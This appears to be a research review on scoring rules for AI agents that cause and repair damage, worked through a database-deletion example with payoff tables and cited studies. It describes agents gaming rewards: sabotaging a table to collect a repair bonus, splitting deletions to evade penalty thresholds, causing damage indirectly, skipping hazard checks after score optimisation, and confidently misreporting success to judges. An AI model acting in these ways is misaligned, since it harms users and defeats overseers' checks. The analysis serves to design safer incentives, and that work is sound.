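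Fully trained models don't always choose the action that earns them the most reward. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a game in which an agent can earn a small reward for itself or accept a deduction from its reward to discover a hazard that threatens another agent. This is a different kind of moral hazard, in which one party bears the burden of taking care and others get most of the benefit. With the game's numbers, checking for the hazard is the better choice for the agent only if its share of the team's reward is above 0.35 plus the deduction.

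GPT-5.6 Sol followed that rule closely, never choosing the check when its share was just below the threshold and always choosing it when its share was just above. Claude Fable 5 chose the check in 97.9% of the cases where doing so reduced its reward, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, although both worked out the payoffs correctly. In some of their explanations, they put the other agent's safety first. Models like these might repair or report damage without being rewarded for it, at least until training on a score taught them otherwise.

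Malenfant also shows that optimizing for a score can lead a model to stop checking for hazards. An automatic method rewrote the instructions of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise its score in the game. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which the model paid for the check fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The hazard in these games was always the option that looked most valuable, so the new instructions let the model avoid it without checking. When Malenfant moved the hazard, the success rate fell to 12.5% in one version of the game and to zero in another.

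## Scoring rules compared on the same cases

Rewarding repairs can encourage accidents, and penalizing accidents can leave an agent with no reason to repair them. We can see which scoring rules avoid both problems by applying each of them to the same six runs of the database task:

- *Careful:* the agent checks the tables, makes a backup and deletes the test table.
- *Lucky:* the agent guesses which table to delete and happens to be right.
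- *Repaired:* the agent guesses wrong, deletes the customer table, restores it and finishes the task.
- *Left:* the agent guesses wrong and leaves the customer table deleted.
- *Sabotaged:* the agent deletes the customer table on purpose, restores it and finishes the task.
- *Inherited:* an employee deleted the customer table before the agent started, and the agent restores it and finishes the task.

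Under a good rule, the careful run scores higher than the repaired accident, which scores higher than damage left in place. Sabotage scores lower than doing the task without it, and repairing the employee's mistake scores higher than ignoring it.

A rule that penalises only damage scores the lucky run above the careful one, because nothing went wrong in the lucky run and the careful run took extra effort for checks. Such a rule can still favour care if careful agents score higher on average across all runs, including those where a guess causes an accident and those where it turns out to be right.

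### When repair pays

Suppose the customer table is already gone. If the agent leaves it that way, it bears the standing-damage penalty U. If it attempts a restore, it spends m. It then has a chance s of success, which earns the bonus C if there is one, and a chance 1 − s of bearing U after all. The attempt scores higher if

sC − (1 − s)U − m > −U

Adding U to both sides and collecting terms gives the repair condition:

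s(C + U) > m

The step penalty D doesn't appear because the agent has already lost it. With s = 0.9, U = 20, m = 1 and no bonus, the left side is 18 and the right side is 1, so the agent should repair the damage even without a bonus. With s at 0.16, the best unaided recovery rate that Dokme and colleagues measured, the left side is still 3.2. Leaving the damage would be better for the agent only if fewer than one repair attempt in 20 succeeded.

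In this condition, a point of bonus counts as much as a point of penalty. A developer could set U at 20 with no bonus, or U at 15 with a bonus of 5, and the agent would be equally willing to repair. But the second choice gives the agent much less reason to avoid accidents, because each point moved from the penalty to the bonus raises the agent's score after an accident by one point, whether the repair succeeds or fails. Without a step penalty, moving 5 points turns an average loss of 3 per accident into an average gain of 2.

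### The scores

In the table, a correct final database earns 20 points. An agent that leaves the customer table deleted earns none, and this 20-point loss is U. The careful agent loses 2 points for its checks, and a restore deducts 1. To keep the comparison simple, only the careful run includes the deduction for checks. The last column shows the average score for an agent that always guesses, deletes the wrong table one time in ten and succeeds in nine restores out of ten. Being careful scores better than guessing only if that average is below the careful run's 18.

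| Scoring rule | Careful | Lucky | Repaired | Left | Sabotaged | Inherited | Average if careless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | 18 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 | 19.7 |
| Outcome plus recovery bonus of 5 | 18 | 20 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 20.15 |
| All reward clamped to 0 after a violation | 18 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 or 0 | 18 |
| Summed costs, at a price of 17 per wrong deletion | 18 | 20 | 2 | −17 | 2 | 19 | 18 |
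| Step penalty of 18 plus standing-damage penalty of 20 | 18 | 20 | 1 | −18 | 1 | 19 | 17.9 |
| Reputation mark worth 10 for each rollback | 18 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 18.7 |
| Violations and recovery reported separately | No violation, done | No violation, done | 1 new violation, done | 1 new violation, not done | 1 new violation, done | 1 inherited violation, done | No single score |
| Process and outcome judged separately | Pass, pass | Fail, pass | Fail, pass | Fail, fail | Fail, pass | Pass, pass | No single score |

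Outcome-only scoring gives the repaired accident a higher score than the careful run, because restoring takes less work than checking. But it makes sabotage pointless and rewards the agent for repairing the employee's mistake. Its main weakness is that it misses harm the final check doesn't cover. *UndoBench* tested agents on tasks where an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost. Agents that simply retried caused duplicate effects, such as a second charge to a customer, in 53% of trials. A grader that read only the final answer could pass such an agent and fail one that had safely stopped.

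With a bonus of 5, the repaired accident and the sabotage both score 24, more than any run without damage. Shrinking the bonus helps only until the agent gets better at restoring. At its present level of skill, sabotage raises the agent's expected score if the bonus is above about 3.3. Once every restore succeeds, even a bonus of 3 gives the agent a net gain of 2 points for deleting the table and restoring it. *What Broke & Why* similarly concludes, about bonuses more generally, that re-tuning their weights only moves the exploit elsewhere. A developer could give the bonus only for repairing damage that somebody else caused, if the cause can be identified, or use a potential-based reward, which doesn't require that information.

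### Clamping reward after a violation

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a much harsher rule. A program called a reward monitor tracks whether an agent is meeting a list of formally written conditions and calculates a reward at every step. If the agent breaks a safety condition, which must hold throughout the run, the monitor replaces all later reward with a fixed number, either zero or negative. Adalat and Belardinelli want to prevent an agent from getting back to a positive score after an unsafe act, such as a self-driving car running a red light.

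Unlike a car that has run a red light, the database agent can undo the damage by restoring the customer table. Under this rule, it scores 0 whether or not it restores the table. If the fixed number is −1 per step instead, a three-step restore loses 3 points and earns nothing, so the agent scores highest by ending the run immediately.

The agent also loses nothing more by doing further damage, which matters because cleanup often goes wrong. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) found in *CONTRA* that a mistaken tool call can lead an agent to take compensating actions that make the mistake worse.

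Clamping deters accidents less when the agent has less reward left to earn. In the table, all 20 points come at the end, so an accident loses all of them, and careful and careless agents tie at 18. If the agent had already earned 15 of the 20 for earlier parts of the job, an accident would lose it only the remaining 5, so it would have less and less reason to be careful as it neared the end.

The agent's score in the inherited case depends on how the developer words the safety condition. If the condition is that the agent never deletes the customer table, the agent can restore the table and score 19. If the condition is that the customer table always exists, it is already false when the agent starts, and the agent earns nothing for restoring the table. Adalat and Belardinelli's monitors read labels attached to states, which makes it easier to write a condition about whether the table exists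 than one about who deleted it.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes a related but stricter technique. Designers can enforce a strict limit by sending an agent that violates it to a failure state it can never leave, with a heavy penalty. This removes both the reward for repairing damage and the opportunity to do so.

### Summing costs over a run

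Constrained reinforcement learning keeps reward and damage in separate accounts. The designer defines a cost for each unsafe event and sets a limit d on the average total. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average reward J(π) whose average cost J_c(π) stays within the limit:

maximize J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A common method gives each unit of cost a price λ, which Kushwaha and colleagues call the price of violating the constraint. The agent learns from its reward minus λ times its cost, and the trainer adjusts the price after each round:

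new λ = old λ + α × (average cost − d)

where α sets the size of the adjustment and λ never goes below zero.

Suppose each wrong deletion counts as 1, the limit is 0.02 wrong deletions per task and α is 10. A careless agent makes 0.1 wrong deletions per task, so the penalty per wrong deletion rises by 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 each round. After 22 rounds the penalty passes 17, the point above which a careful agent scores higher. If the agent then stopped making wrong deletions, the penalty would fall by 0.2 each round until a careless agent scored higher again. In theory the penalty settles near 17, with the agent careless in about one task in five.

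Under this rule, the developer doesn't have to calculate the penalty or keep revising it. In this example, the penalty would rise from about 2.2 to 17 as the success rate of restores rose from 16% to 90%, whereas a fixed step penalty could become too small. Repair is still worthwhile, because the penalty applies to the deletion and a correct final database still earns 20 points.

These results assume that the designer penalizes the deletion itself. If the penalty instead accumulates for every step the table is missing, an agent that restores tables quickly receives a very small penalty.

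A limit on the total also doesn't account for how the damage is distributed. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that it treats rare, severe harm the same as frequent, mild harm. They propose measuring the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps, as a share of the run. In their example, two agents enter a forbidden zone and build up similar total costs, but one stays inside for 8 steps in a row and the other for at most 3. This measure would detect a database agent that left the customer table missing for a long time. However, an agent that repeatedly deleted the table and quickly restored it would look safer than it was, because each unsafe stretch would be short.

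*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots, points out that GRPO can still favour a high-reward run that exceeds the cost limit if the trainer simply subtracts a penalty from the reward. It therefore calculates separate advantages for reward and cost, then combines them using the penalty weight.

This might also avoid the limit of about −2.6 on the advantage of a single accident in a group of eight. If the trainer calculates the cost advantage separately and subtracts three times its value, this term alone contributes about −7.9.

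### A step penalty with a standing-damage penalty

A step penalty of 18 combined with a standing-damage penalty of 20 meets every requirement. In an accident, the agent loses 18 points for the deletion, 1 for the attempted restore and an average of 2 for failed restores, or 21 in all. Carelessness therefore loses an average of 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 points per task and saves only 2. Once the table is gone, the repair condition still favours restoring it. Sabotage lowers the score from 20 to 1. An agent that finds the employee's damage takes no unsafe step, so it scores 19 if it restores the table and 0 if it doesn't.

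The rule works because its two penalties have different effects. The step penalty, like a stepwise baseline that counts only losses, discourages accidents without discouraging repair. The standing-damage penalty gives the agent a reason to repair.

The margin in favour of care is only 0.1 points, and it would disappear if restores always worked. A larger step penalty would widen the margin without affecting the repair condition, but the penalty for concealing an accident would then have to rise too.

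This rule still gives the lucky run 2 points more than the careful run, unless the scorer can also detect and penalize a missing backup.

### Separate reports and separate verdicts

Zhu and colleagues keep a violation from before recovery on record even if the agent repairs its effects, and they separately count any violations that the recovery adds. Their controller may keep working in a damaged environment as long as its actions add no violation that its checks cover, but an earlier violation still prevents the task from counting as a safe completion.

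This method distinguishes the database agent's own accident from the employee's mistake if the record begins when the agent starts work. But if the developer opens a new record when the cleanup starts, the agent's deletion counts as an earlier violation, and an agent that caused the damage gets the same report as one that only fixed it.

Separate reporting provides the information needed to calculate the two-part penalty, but it doesn't specify how many points to give. To apply that penalty, the developer subtracts 18 points for each new violation and gives 20 for a correct final database.

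Cao and colleagues judge an agent's process separately from its outcome. A language model reads the company's policy and the whole transcript, then checks whether the agent met standards such as following the policy, reporting its data accurately and doing what it said it would do. This is the only approach in the table that can fault the lucky run, and only if the policy requires a backup. When the verdicts on process and outcome are kept separate, the careful run ranks first, the repaired accident next and the unrepaired damage last.

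Cao and colleagues then lose this order when they multiply the task result by six pass-or-fail verdicts. A single failure reduces the score to zero, so a repaired accident scores the same as one the agent left alone. They acknowledge that this treats all violations as equally serious, and suggest weighting them by risk.

The combined score is still useful for exposing bad procedure. On τ-bench's shop tasks, it lowered GPT-5's success rate from 79% to 58% and Mistral Large 3's from 68% to 16%. Kimi K2 Thinking trailed Mistral on the ordinary score but ranked above it on the combined score, having dropped only from 61% to 27%.

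### A lasting mark for each rollback

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes a mark for every rollback that lowers the reputation of the agent that caused the failure. An agent would therefore lose some reputation when it repairs its own accident, but not when it restores a table after an employee's mistake.

Suppose the mark is equivalent to losing R points, whether or not the repair succeeds. An accident then loses the agent an average of 3 + R points, so the agent scores higher by being careful only if R is above 17. But an attempted repair is worth 18 points and now loses the agent 1 + R, so the agent repairs its own damage only if R is below 17. With these numbers, no mark encourages both care and repair. If the agent lost 30 points instead of 20 for leaving the damage, any R between 16 and 26 would work. Applying the mark to the deletion instead of the rollback would remove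 the upper limit and make the mark a step penalty that follows the agent from task to task.

A reputation also has to stay attached to the agent. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models markets in which agents have reputations but no permanent identities. In one version, misconduct lowers an agent's score but leaves its track record intact, and in another, the agent loses both. In either case, an agent with a long, good record has much more to lose than a new agent or one whose owner can re-register it under another name.

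### Finding and labelling the unsafe step

A penalty for unsafe steps works only if someone can identify them. In a training simulator, the developer can often write a program that detects a wrong deletion. In more varied tasks, a model may have to judge each action. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a model to check an agent's tool calls before they run, and to identify the unsafe step in a whole trajectory and explain why it is unsafe. After the first stage of training, the model raised too many false alarms and was much less accurate on safe examples than on unsafe ones. A second stage adjusted for this gap.

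Judges make both kinds of error. When Cao and colleagues checked 150 of their judge's findings by hand, they confirmed 89.3%. Agents can also mislead a judge without meaning to. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that language-model judges tend to believe agents that confidently report success, whether or not they succeeded. A confident report that the agent has restored everything could therefore hide damage from the judge as well as the user.

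With a step penalty of 18, careless runs again score higher on average than careful ones if the scorer misses more than about 5.6% of wrong deletions, because the average penalty then falls below 17. False alarms can also remove the advantage of being careful, since a careful run contains more actions and gives a judge more chances to flag something by mistake. If the judge wrongly flagged careful runs just 0.6 percentage points more often than careless ones, that advantage would disappear.

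A step penalty of 40 is much more robust. Even if the scorer misses one wrong deletion in ten, careful runs still score 1.9 points higher than careless ones. They stay ahead unless the judge wrongly flags careful runs at least 4.75 percentage points more often than careless ones.

Very large penalties can remove the agent's incentive to attempt tasks. If the penalty is 180 points and the judge wrongly flags one careful run in ten, a careful agent loses an average of 18 points per run to false alarms. This cancels the 18 points a careful run earns, so the agent would do just as well by refusing every task.

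*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) shows how hard it is to avoid both recklessness and excess caution. It tested 16 models as family doctors who had to decide whether to treat a simulated patient or refer the patient to a specialist. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the most accurate diagnoses, at 70.0%, but failed to refer 67.2% of the patients who needed a specialist. Kimi K2.6 failed to refer only 40.3% of those patients, but referred 71.8% of the patients it should have treated. Chen and colleagues tested the models as they were, so penalties didn't cause these errors. But a developer who penalized only missed referrals would push a model towards making unnecessary ones, as Kimi did.

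### Splitting damage, causing it indirectly and hiding it

An agent can also change its penalty by dividing up its work differently. Suppose the scorer flags any command that wrongly deletes more than 100 customer records. An agent that deletes 1,000 records in batches of 50 avoids the step penalty, and if it restores them all, it also passes the final check.

Deducting 18 points for every wrong deletion has the opposite effect. The agent loses 360 points for its 20 small batches but only 18 for one command that deletes everything. It therefore scores higher by using the more dangerous command, which also gives a user less time to step in. Deducting 0.018 points per record avoids both problems, because the agent loses 18 points for 1,000 records however it deletes them. Eckel and colleagues' objection then applies, since the agent loses as many points for 1,000 minor incidents that each delete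 one record as for a single incident that deletes 1,000.

It can also be difficult to decide who caused the damage. A log will show which agent ran a delete command, but an agent can cause a deletion without running one. Suppose an agent changes a setting on Monday, and on Tuesday an automatic job deletes the customer table because of that change. If the scorer doesn't trace the cause, the agent avoids the step penalty under the two-part rule, though it still has a reason to restore the table. A bonus for repairing other people's damage is much more vulnerable, because the agent could collect it for repairing damage it caused itself.

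*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* leaves open the related question of who is legally responsible for carrying out a remedy when one company's agent causes the failure and another company's agent authorized the remedy in advance.

Residual harm weakens all of these rules if neither the final check nor the judge detects it. A step penalty can partly compensate, because the developer can set it to the average harm that repairs leave behind without measuring the harm in each run. If a repaired deletion typically leaves 30 units of harm, a step penalty of 30 means the agent loses 33 points per accident on average. Carelessness then loses 3.3 points per task and saves 2. This makes the agent more careful but doesn't make its repairs more thorough, because it loses the same 30 points however much it recovers.

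### Which rules researchers have tried in training

Developers have trained language-model agents on scores based only on outcomes, and researchers have trained models with bonuses for correcting written answers. The evidence for the other rules is more limited or comes from settings that don't involve repair.

Adalat and Belardinelli trained simple agents, not language models, in 12 simulated environments, including balancing tasks and small gridworlds. They compared complete reward monitors with each environment's original reward and never tested clamping on its own. In the conveyor-belt world, where the agent has to save a vase, average task completion was about 29% with their more detailed monitor and 61% with the original reward. They say the task is hard to learn with the monitor because an agent that doesn't save the vase within four or five steps permanently loses access to much of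 the reward. This suggests that clamping could slow learning, though other differences between the rewards may also have contributed to the gap.

Summed costs have better support. Chen and colleagues trained a medical agent with a version of GRPO that enforces cost limits. They used limits because an agent may accept a fixed penalty if the reward for accuracy is large enough. Their agent did better than agents trained without such limits, but its safety was still far from clinically acceptable. The agent can't correct a missed referral, because each consultation ends once it treats or refers the patient. The result supports cost limits as a way to prevent mistakes, but doesn't show how they affect repair.

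Training on separate scores for different aspects of an agent's conduct also looks promising. *RUBAS* (2026) scores complete trajectories on helpfulness and on the safety of the agent's tool choices, tool inputs and replies. Reinforcement learning on these scores made several models safer without making them less useful. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also trains tool-using models by reinforcement learning (GRPO), with a combined reward for safe tool use and appropriate refusals over a whole trajectory. With either method, a developer would still have to decide how many points an agent should lose for accidental damage that it repaired.

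Zhu and colleagues have used separate reporting to evaluate agents but not to train them. They gave two small open models the same interrupted tasks, with and without advice from a planning program. The models safely completed 30 of 58 tasks with the advice and 9 without it. The reputation mark is only a proposal.

The two-part penalty also appears to be untested as a training rule for tool-using agents. In the closest experiment, Shen's, agents lost a point for any violation and had no way to repair one, so the experiment tested something like a step penalty alone.
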